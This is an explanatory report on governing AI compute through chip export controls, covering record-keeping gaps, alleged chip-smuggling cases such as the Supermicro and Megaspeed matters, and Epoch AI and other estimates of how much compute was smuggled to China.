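# Governing AI compute when chip resale and cloud rental go unobserved

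## What do compute rules control, and which transactions can a regulator not see?

Compute governance is the attempt to steer the development of artificial intelligence (AI) through rules on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. People measure compute by counting either chips or the arithmetic operations performed. Most of it comes from AI chips, data-centre processors such as Nvidia's H100 and B200, which operators connect by the thousand. The United States has restricted exports of such chips since October 2022, and the European Union places extra duties on developers who train models with more than a set amount of compute.

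Rules like these depend on a regulator being able to find out who holds the chips and who is using them. But owners resell chips and data centres rent out time on them, and the government may not know about either. A hidden trade is a resale, transfer or rental that the regulator does not observe. How much damage it does depends on which facts the regulator needs to apply the rule.

### Why governments regulate chips

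*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) made the first full case for regulating AI through its hardware. AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and finished models are hard to control because they are easy to copy and share. A chip, however, is a physical object that the seller gives up when the buyer receives it.

Sastry and colleagues name four properties of AI compute. Large-scale training is detectable, because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre that draws a lot of power. Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever has one can keep others from using it. They are also quantifiable, since their computing power is easy to measure and report. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated, with a few firms dominating chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the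 finest circuits. A government could use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets to build it, and enforce prohibitions.

The properties that make compute governable are strongest while the chip is still with its maker. A maker can refuse to sell to a buyer, but after the sale the buyer decides who else can buy or rent the chip. Chips are made by a few firms but then traded by many, often small ones. A large data centre is hard to hide, but its power use does not show who is renting the machines inside. Sastry and colleagues themselves list diversion (moving a chip from its declared buyer or location to one the rules forbid) among the feasibility problems, along with specialised models that are dangerous despite needing little compute.

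### The units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and lawmakers use FLOP to measure the total work in a training run. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. US export rules measure chip speed by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. On 16-bit numbers it runs at about half the speed, which gives about the same TPP.

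Researchers mostly use the H100-equivalent to add up different makes of chip. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The speeds come from specifications, and chips can run slower in use.

The US rule of November 2026 has a threshold of 12 million TPP, equivalent to 750 H100s at 16,000 TPP each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same number of chips, citing TechCrunch. On 16-bit numbers, 750 H100s can perform at most about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. They would need about 154 days at full speed to reach 10^25 FLOP, or a little over a year at 40 per cent of full speed, a more realistic rate for a training run. A limit on chips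 therefore restricts speed, and a user who stays under it can still exceed a limit on total work by running the chips for longer.

### Three kinds of rule

Export controls decide who may receive chips. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), US law until November 2026 required a licence for advanced chips going to about 40 countries. It also required one for chips going anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. To apply the first rule, a regulator has to observe shipments across borders. A sale between two companies in the same city can breach the second rule, so the regulator would have to observe every transfer and know who owns the buyer.

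Caps limit how much compute any one party may hold. Suppose a law allows each company 1,000 H100-equivalents, and a company buys 900 from a distributor and another 900 second-hand from a failed start-up. Each order looks lawful to its seller. Only someone who sees both purchases, and subtracts any chips the company has since sold, can tell that it is over the limit. Enforcing a cap therefore requires a running balance for every holder, and a holder can evade the cap by buying through several companies whose common ownership nobody has traced. Sastry and colleagues discuss a cap that would avoid some of this bookkeeping by physically limiting how many chips can be networked together. This would make a hoard of chips less useful for one large training run.

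Training thresholds apply to how developers use compute, regardless of who owns it. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must assess and mitigate that risk and report serious incidents. To apply this threshold, a regulator has to know the total compute used to train a model across all the data centres that the developer owned or rented. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them. A US executive order of October 2023 also required cloud providers to report very large clusters, but the government revoked the order in January 2025.

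The same hidden trade can defeat one rule without affecting another. A secret resale to a Chinese company breaches an export control even if it involves only one server. It breaches a cap only if it takes the buyer over the limit, and it doesn't affect a training threshold as long as the developer reports its total training compute honestly. A secret rental transfers no chips, so a restricted company can use one to train its model without anyone breaching a control on shipments.

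### US controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American export controls. It has changed them so often that any claim about them needs a date.

- October 2022: BIS imposed controls on advanced chips, on computers that contain them and on chipmaking equipment, with the aim of restricting China's access.
- October 2023: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in effect from 17 November of that year, extended the licence requirement to more countries and to companies with headquarters or parents in arms-embargoed countries, wherever they operate. It also redrew the technical line. As Export Compliance Daily reported, the main category now covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if they also packed enough performance into each square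 millimetre. BIS wanted to catch chips that had fallen just below the 2022 limits and were still useful for training. An H100 exceeds the 4,800 line more than three times over.
- January 2025: In the last days of the Biden administration BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Its stated purpose, in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security, was to regulate the spread of the most advanced models and of "large clusters" of chips.
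- May 2025: Under the Trump administration BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: BIS began to consider licences for some earlier-generation chips to China case by case, where it had previously presumed denial. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a law firm's guide, lists shipment limits, customer screening and independent testing among the conditions.
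- November 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on the 19th. It extended the controls to some rented compute, added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

For eighteen months, the regulations contained a rule that BIS had promised not to enforce. Some of the rule's provisions had codified earlier BIS guidance, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies could not be sure whether those provisions still applied.

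### The path of one server

Nvidia designs the chips in an eight-H100 server, a contract manufacturer (foundry) fabricates them, and either the foundry or a specialist firm packages them. Records are good at this stage. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and packagers to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip, unless the designer's status or another permitted ground rebuts that presumption. They therefore have reason to keep evidence of what the chip is and who designed it.

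In the first sale, a chip or server leaves its maker. Nvidia may sell directly to the final customer, or to a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, and both sides keep the purchase order and invoice. When the goods leave the United States, the exporter or its freight agent must file the shipment's details electronically before departure. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can read these filings, but the public cannot. Because chipmakers do not consistently disclose their volumes, outsiders have to estimate even the total of first sales. In most of Epoch AI's ranges, the high end is about twice the low end.

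Many servers next pass to a distributor. The few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely sell to final customers. They sell to numerous smaller resellers around the world. For each sale, the two parties have an invoice and the carrier has an air waybill or bill of lading. But a US agency that wants a foreign reseller's books usually needs help from the reseller's country. Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to follow the full paper trail of every chip. They would largely limit document checks to whether US companies and their foreign subsidiaries sell directly to prohibited customers, although US export law also binds foreign resellers.

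Once a server is installed in a data centre, the operator probably lists it by serial number for its own purposes, but US record-keeping rules do not generally require this. BIS holds licence applications and export filings, which Avellar and Grunewald point out show cumulative past shipments but not what is on the site today. They mention one exception, a programme for pre-approved data centres that required members to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the November 2026 rule rescinded that programme. Some host governments are moving towards requiring disclosure. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

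The last party is the tenant, the company that pays to use the chips remotely. This is cloud rental, which US rules call remote access. Nothing is shipped, so there is no waybill or export filing. To bill the customer, the cloud provider records which chips the customer used, for how many hours, and how they were networked. Ansari rates these records as the most readily available monitoring tool, but each provider holds only its own. The records do not cover chips that a company runs on its own premises, and nobody adds up what one customer rents from several providers. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes how, until November 2026, companies from restricted countries could rent abroad the chips they could not buy. Exporters must now obtain records of a foreign data centre's know-your-customer checks, which cover who its customers are, who owns them and what they will do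 with the compute.

### Missing, unshared and false records

Some of the information a regulator needs is not in any document. Without inventory logs, there may be no record of where a given chip is now. No single cloud provider's records show how much compute a developer uses across several providers. A legal power to demand documents does not help if the documents do not exist. Someone must first be made responsible for creating them, whether through compulsory inventories or an international chip registry of the kind Sastry and colleagues discuss.

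More often, a record exists but the people who could use it have no access. Examples include reseller invoices, cloud bills and, for outside auditors, export filings. The remedy is a right of access through a reporting duty, an agreement between governments, or the secure platform on which Avellar and Grunewald suggest the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could share filings with accredited auditors. Confidentiality is an obstacle, and some of it is required by law. When a commenter asked BIS in 2023 to publish more licensing data, the bureau replied that statute requires it to withhold certain information unless release is in the national interest.

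False records are harder to deal with, because sharing them more widely does not correct them. US prosecutors allege that one smuggling network relabelled AI chips in American warehouses and declared them as "adapters", and that another group drew up fake contracts with end users in Malaysia and Thailand. Verifying such records requires evidence that the forger does not control. Morrison Foerster suggests checking whether the payment came from someone not named in the shipping documents, and whether the supposed data centre has enough power and cooling to run what it ordered.

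A site visit is stronger evidence, but it can also be staged. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle servers to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the plan was for inspectors to find non-working replicas, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers that had already left. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the stickers for tampering and test whether the equipment works.

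## How have restricted chips left the recorded supply chain?

Most public knowledge of diverted AI chips comes from US criminal cases. Indictments contain allegations that prosecutors still have to prove, and defendants who plead guilty admit only the conduct their pleas cover. By early December 2026, the case with the fullest admissions involved about $50 million of chips. The cases worth billions of dollars rested mostly on allegations and, for one company, on a discrepancy between two tallies of its chips.

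### Front companies

Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in 2025 to smuggling Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. According to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, Hsu founded the Texas company in 2014 but left it inactive until October 2024. Over roughly the next eight months, working from a vacant office suite with a fake address, he bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of chips from a supplier in North Carolina. His first sale was worth $10.8 million. The chips, labelled "Computer Servers" in the paperwork, went to Singapore and then, without the required licence, to Hong Kong. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million of chips reached China.

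A supplier that looked into Hao Global, its new customer, would have found that the company was ten years old and had done little or no business, yet was ordering chips worth millions. The payments were another warning sign. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reported the US attorney's statement that Hsu funded the scheme with more than $50 million in wire transfers tied to China, some from a logistics company in Hong Kong. Hsu's bank was probably better placed than the supplier to notice these transfers.

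Prosecutors describe a similar front in Tampa, Florida, where a supposed property firm called Janford Realtor bought chips for China. The firm had never completed a property deal, which a seller could again have checked before the first order. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reports that 400 Nvidia A100s allegedly reached China this way between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement disrupted two further attempts, involving ten supercomputers and 50 H200s.

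### Earthmade Computer

Earthmade Computer, a California server business, would have looked more like an ordinary customer. Prosecutors indicted its owner, Greg Lui, on 29 September 2026 for conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiring to launder money. He allegedly sent servers worth more than $300 million to China (Justice Department, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Prosecutors say he and others bought the servers in 2023 and 2024, gave the manufacturers false information about the end users, and routed the servers through Malaysia and Singapore. Exports to those two countries didn't require a licence at the time, so the shipments looked lawful to anyone who believed the paperwork. No court has tested these allegations.

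According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), Earthmade ordered 27 servers with H100s from a US manufacturer for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. The packing list showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur, but prosecutors allege that one of Lui's co-conspirators emailed a Malaysian government official soon afterwards to say that all 27 had gone to China.

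Payments to Earthmade were an earlier clue to the alleged smuggling. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally earn a fee for moving other people's goods, so paying for the goods themselves suggests that someone else gave them the money. But the manufacturers that sold Earthmade the servers couldn't automatically see payments into its bank account.

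### Supermicro's pass-through buyer

The largest criminal case concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), of San Jose. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, the general manager of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian firm, named only as "Company-1", order servers as though for its own use. Prosecutors say that many were assembled in the United States and passed through Supermicro's Taiwan facilities on their way to Company-1, and that a logistics company then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

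Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million of them reached China, a figure that covers only late April to mid-May 2025. In a passage quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), they also allege that most of the servers Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction ended up there. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion was diverted.

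Sun pleaded guilty in autumn 2026 to four counts, which The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang is still at large, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Supermicro is not a defendant. The company said in August, after an independent review, that its current senior management did not know of the scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the intermediary was a Thai company and the customer was Alibaba, which denies receiving the servers.

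The order book was the first useful record when compared with the buyer's data-centre space. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 could not store or use the quantities it was buying. Supermicro's compliance staff evidently had doubts too, because they put holds on shipments and began audits as the orders grew. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a close reading of the indictment, Liaw and Chang worked to have the holds removed. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough capacity. A landlord or electricity supplier could have contradicted a false lease, but only if someone outside the deal had asked them.

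### The staged inspections

Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers during an audit visit in August 2025, but prosecutors say the real machines had already gone to China and the auditors were looking at non-working replicas. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of these replicas at the sites where Company-1 was supposed to be keeping its purchases. Prosecutors also say that Chang helped manage access during audits and arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

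The US Commerce Department had planned the next inspection for December 2025, and surveillance cameras in the warehouse recorded Sun and another broker preparing for it. They took replicas out of their boxes, used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, stuck them onto the replicas and boxes, and repacked everything. Prosecutors allege that Sun then posed as an assistant at a law firm representing the buyer and answered the inspectors' questions.

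Even if the replicas were convincing, inspectors should have asked why the servers were still in a warehouse. Company-1 had supposedly spent billions of dollars on them, and a cloud company earns nothing from servers in boxes. An inspection also shows only what is on site that day. Epoch AI's list of diversions includes 2,400 chips handled by a broker who called himself William, although his $120 million order was large enough to require a site visit by Nvidia staff.

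### Megaspeed's missing chips

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, differs because nobody has publicly established that chips were diverted. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs across Megaspeed's sites, roughly 50,000 fewer than the reported imports.

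That difference doesn't show that 50,000 chips went to China. Some could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not count, and Megaspeed could have sold some to a permitted buyer. Epoch AI lists the 50,000 among alleged diversions, but its model allows that none were diverted. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* repeats a Financial Times report that Alibaba is Megaspeed's largest customer and lent it money through subsidiaries. Having Chinese customers doesn't settle whether Megaspeed diverted chips, because renting chips outside China to a Chinese company was generally lawful until November 2026.

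Comparing Megaspeed's import total with an inventory of its sites was the most likely way to reveal a problem. US investigators began looking at the company in 2024, after their own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. According to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, they asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June. That same month, US and Singaporean officers inspected the company on site. By December 2026, neither government had published a count reconciling the imports with the inventory.

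Megaspeed's chips have been hard to trace partly because they and the company were in different countries. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* reported that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the chips Megaspeed bought from Nvidia "did not even enter Singapore". Singapore is investigating whether the company made false declarations about its purchases, and Malaysia is investigating whether Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary re-exported servers. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported that Malaysian officials still could not say after months of work whether any such shipment had occurred, while the prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left. Malaysia has required permits for exporting or trans-shipping these chips only since July 2025, so an earlier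 shipment would have no permit to check.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said there was no evidence of illegal transfers, and Nvidia said its own review had found no diversion. In November 2026 Megaspeed hired a US law firm to count all its GPUs, though it did not disclose how many it owned. Later that month the US Commerce Department added it to a trade blacklist, which means Megaspeed needs approval to obtain US exports and will probably not get it. The News' *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* reported that Singapore has continued its own inquiry. The US criminal investigation remained open at the start of December.

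Megaspeed's ownership is also disputed. Nvidia described it as wholly owned and operated outside China, with no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced it to a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Even when a seller is right to cut off a company, the decision covers only that company. HeadTopics' *Geheimniskrämer umgehen Chinas Chip-Embargo*, a German summary of an investigation by Le Monde, describes a new company, Novagate, with the same director and contact address as Megaspeed. Novagate reportedly bought another $300 million of Nvidia equipment in the first five months of 2026. A seller would have needed to compare directors and addresses to connect the two companies.

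### Records at the Chinese end

Smugglers have to hide a chip's destination from US authorities, but buyers in China have less reason to hide the purchase. Chinese law does not prohibit the sale of export-controlled chips, as Epoch AI points out, so purchases can appear in ordinary Chinese contracts and accounts.

C4ADS searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts and supplied them through companies without credentials. Most of the institutions had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. C4ADS published its findings in September 2026, eight to fourteen months after the purchases. Such contracts identify the buyer, but they may not show who exported the chips or where the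 chips left the lawful supply chain.

Using trade data from Southeast Asia and India, C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The first record to reveal the onward shipment was the export entry for the second leg, which a US export filing for the first leg would not contain. These findings come from documents, and C4ADS says only that the chips "likely" reached Chinese users. It considers its counts almost certainly too low because it looked at six months of procurement records and could count only chips named in a document.

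Serial numbers can link a server's recorded sale to its later location. HeadTopics reports that Bloomberg used them to match 22 Dell servers with H100s, bought for a cloud project in Singapore, to the assets of a data centre near Shanghai. The serial numbers were in the data centre's financing papers.

### Large diversions and small resellers

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 130,000 of the roughly 157,000 chips in Epoch AI's list of diversion allegations from 2024 and 2025, or more than four-fifths. The smallest case on the list involves a college student with six chips. But the list includes only cases that prosecutors and journalists noticed, and they may be more likely to notice large schemes.

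Reporting from inside China suggests that many resellers sell restricted chips there. Epoch AI cites a July 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation that found more than 70 distributors advertising online, many with only dozens of chips to sell. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops the following month, and one vendor described orders of 200 to 300 chips. Some of these chips may have come from the large diversions, but Epoch AI says it cannot tell how much the two overlap. A chip sold by a small reseller in Shenzhen may therefore already be counted in a billion-dollar scheme abroad.

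A buyer of $2.5 billion of servers needs buildings and electricity for them, and the seller can ask to see these. A small order gives the seller no such reason to ask. The average shipment in the C4ADS data was worth about $268,000, less than the price of one of Earthmade's servers. Even a large scheme can consist of small transactions. In a case that Singapore widened in November 2026, prosecutors say that two companies bought 917 servers from a third, Aperia International, in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, an average of about 22 servers at a time. Someone would have had to add up both companies' purchases to see the scale. The clue that connected the two companies was that one man was a director of one and chief operating officer of the other.

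### Time to discovery

| Case | Start, as alleged or admitted | First publicly known official action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | November 2024, first shipment | February 2025, agents stop 32 chips in Atlanta | 3 months |
| Supermicro | About October 2023 | December 2025, Commerce inspection | 2 years 2 months |
| Earthmade | January 2024 or earlier | September 2026, indictment | At least 2 years 8 months |
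| ALX Solutions | October 2022 | August 2025, charges | 2 years 10 months |
| Megaspeed | Company founded in 2023; no diversion established | 2024, US inquiry | Under 2 years |

Prosecutors charged two people in the case of ALX Solutions, a small exporter, with sending tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips to China, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) note in *5G CATS*, a paper on tracking chips by radio, that the alleged exports went through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, whose shipping papers were the earliest available clue. In both this case and the Earthmade case, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records long after the chips had moved.

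The gaps in the table are upper limits on how long detection took, since investigators often work in secret before they charge anyone. A lawyer quoted by Gerut says most export-control investigations take years, and Epoch AI notes a long interval between a hold on shipments to Company-1 and the Supermicro indictment. Even if investigators knew earlier, the delay still matters for the controls, because an H100 that reached China in January 2024 could have run for more than two and a half years before the Earthmade indictment.

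Sellers can act much sooner than the authorities. Prosecutors allege that in October 2023 three business partners used a supposed buyer in Thailand to order 750 servers for $170 million, and that 600 of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. Gerut reports that one company's compliance controls stopped the purchase, and that a second order, for 500 servers, also failed. The authorities brought their case in March 2026, almost two and a half years after the first order.

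## How much compute escapes observation, and how is it estimated?

Some smuggling allegations may be wrong and some smuggling has gone unnoticed, so adding up the known cases does not give the total. In April 2026 Epoch AI tried to correct for both problems. Its median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would have come from smugglers.

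Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways, once from chips leaving the lawful supply chain and once from chips reaching buyers in China, and combined the results. It used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a value for each uncertain input from a plausible range and calculates the total. The spread of these totals gives the uncertainty interval.

### From alleged cases to a total

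The estimate of diverted compute starts with Epoch AI's list of 12 alleged cases, which involve roughly 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The H100-equivalent figure is higher because many of the chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwells, and one B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI left out attempts it knew had failed. Supermicro and Megaspeed make up about nine-tenths of the total in H100-equivalents, so doubts about those two cases affect the estimate far more than doubts about the other ten.

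Epoch AI first adjusts the cases downwards, counting between half and all of the Supermicro servers and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, assuming a median accuracy of 80 per cent. Finally, it divides the result by the detection rate, the share of diverted compute that prosecutors or journalists have found. If they have found a quarter, the true total is four times the known amount.

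A simplified calculation shows how much the estimate depends on that last step. Using the midpoint for each of the two largest cases reduces Supermicro from about 141,000 H100-equivalents to 106,000, and Megaspeed from 111,000 to 56,000. Adding roughly 30,000 from the other cases gives about 190,000, and applying the 80 per cent accuracy rate reduces that to 152,000.

| Assumed detection rate | Total diverted (H100-equivalents) | Of which undetected |
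|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 1.4 million |
| 25% | 610,000 | 460,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 | 100,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI's simulation of the diversion side gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and a 90 per cent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. In the table, changing only the detection rate produces almost the same range. Small errors in that rate affect the total most when the rate is low. Raising it from 10 to 11 per cent lowers the total by about 140,000 H100-equivalents, while raising it from 25 to 26 per cent lowers it by only about 23,000.

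The main text of Epoch AI's report gives a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent for the detection rate, with a median of 25 per cent. A footnote gives 10 to 60 per cent, with a median of 24.5 per cent. Using the footnote's figures makes little difference to the central estimate, but it raises the low end of the simplified calculation from 190,000 to 250,000.

### Where the detection rate comes from

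Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled AI chips. Epoch AI based its guess partly on research suggesting that authorities detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. It assumed a higher rate than for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can use the records to find earlier shipments. Tax authorities can learn how much evasion they usually miss by auditing people at random, but Epoch AI had no random audit of exported chips to use.

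The detection rate also has to measure the share of compute found, which can differ greatly from the share of cases found. Investigators could miss hundreds of dealers with a few dozen chips each and still find most of the smuggled compute. At a 10 per cent detection rate, they would have missed the equivalent of nearly ten more schemes as large as the one alleged at Supermicro, or a very large number of small ones.

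Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that the known schemes together set a minimum for the total. Epoch AI disagrees, because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It is still almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000, although its 90 per cent interval starts slightly below that.

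New smuggling cases do not necessarily raise the estimate. The Earthmade indictment came five months after Epoch AI's report, but it concerned servers bought in 2023 and 2024. If all $300 million was spent on eight-chip servers at the price in the indictment, the shipments contained roughly 8,600 H100s. Epoch AI had already allowed for undetected smuggling, so a case of this size mostly moves chips from the undetected part of the total to the known part. Researchers would have reason to raise the total if they kept finding more or larger cases than the assumed detection rate implied.

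Serial numbers could provide a better test. Investigators could record the serial numbers of a representative sample of smuggled servers on sale in China and check them against the servers in known cases. If a quarter matched, that would suggest a detection rate of about 25 per cent. The Financial Times found that smugglers sold $1 billion of chips in China between April and July 2025, and the same check could show how much of that came from the alleged Supermicro scheme.

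### From vendors to a total

Epoch AI estimates resale in China's grey market by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. It puts the number of vendors between 38 and 150 for 2024, and widens the range to between 20 and 200 for 2025 because fewer journalists counted them. It generally puts annual sales per vendor between 204 and 12,000 chips, but allows for much larger sellers during the months when the United States also banned sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for China.

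For example, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 a year. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 per cent of chips go through the market, since some buyers arrange their own smuggling without a vendor. Dividing by 0.82 gives a total of about 146,000. This example uses values near the middle of the 2024 ranges. Epoch AI's final 2024 estimate, which also draws on the diversion side, is 169,000 chips.

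Epoch AI's simulation also accounts for how vendors' sales move together, giving each vendor some variation of its own and adding a shared element for good and bad years in the market. Fully independent sales would make the total look too certain, because high and low values would largely cancel out, while assuming that every vendor sold the same uncertain amount would make the range unrealistically wide. The simulation produces a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

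Epoch AI then takes a weighted average of the two estimates, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure, because both estimates have a long tail of very high values and averaging them pulls the median up. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely independent. Both rely on some of the same journalism, and five cases appear on both lists, although those five are small.

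### Earlier estimates and shared inputs

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the main earlier estimate. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. CNAS simulated smuggling through shell companies that buy small quantities from resellers, and through real cloud companies that act as fronts, buy in bulk and re-export some of the chips. CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertised stock implied around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considers the data patchy and probably unreliable. More than one seller may also have advertised the same servers.

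*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria's analysis for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extends the CNAS figure to 2025. He counts the 140,000 chips from 2024 as 140,000 H100-equivalents and adds 312,000 for 2025, the median from his own simulation. That median was 240,000 before the Supermicro charges, so one case raised it by 30 per cent.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
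|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 20,000 to 800,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Part of the difference between the last two rows comes from measuring in H100-equivalents rather than chips. In chips, Epoch AI's estimate is 466,000, while the CNAS figure for 2024 and ChinaTalk's for 2025 add up to 378,000. Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes, so its total rises more when converted into H100-equivalents.

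The three estimates cannot confirm one another because they share sources. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS result for 2024, and Epoch AI relies on CNAS for its range for the number of vendors in 2024 and its general range for sales per vendor. All three rely heavily on the same few newspaper investigations. If those journalists overestimated the number of active vendors, all three estimates could be too high. Epoch AI's list of diversion cases is the most independent part, but any estimate based on it depends on the uncertain detection rate.

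Nick Corvino's companion article for ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimates how much computing China's AI services and training runs need, and concludes that the country uses at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. Assuming that only 20 per cent of China's chips are working at any moment, Corvino puts the total at 2.8 million, including rented compute. Zakaria reached nearly the same total by adding up legal, smuggled, domestic and rented chips. But Corvino's total falls to 1.9 million if 30 per cent are working and rises to 5.6 million if 10 per cent are. That range is several times wider than the entire smuggling estimate, so the agreement between the two totals is weak evidence of how many chips were smuggled.

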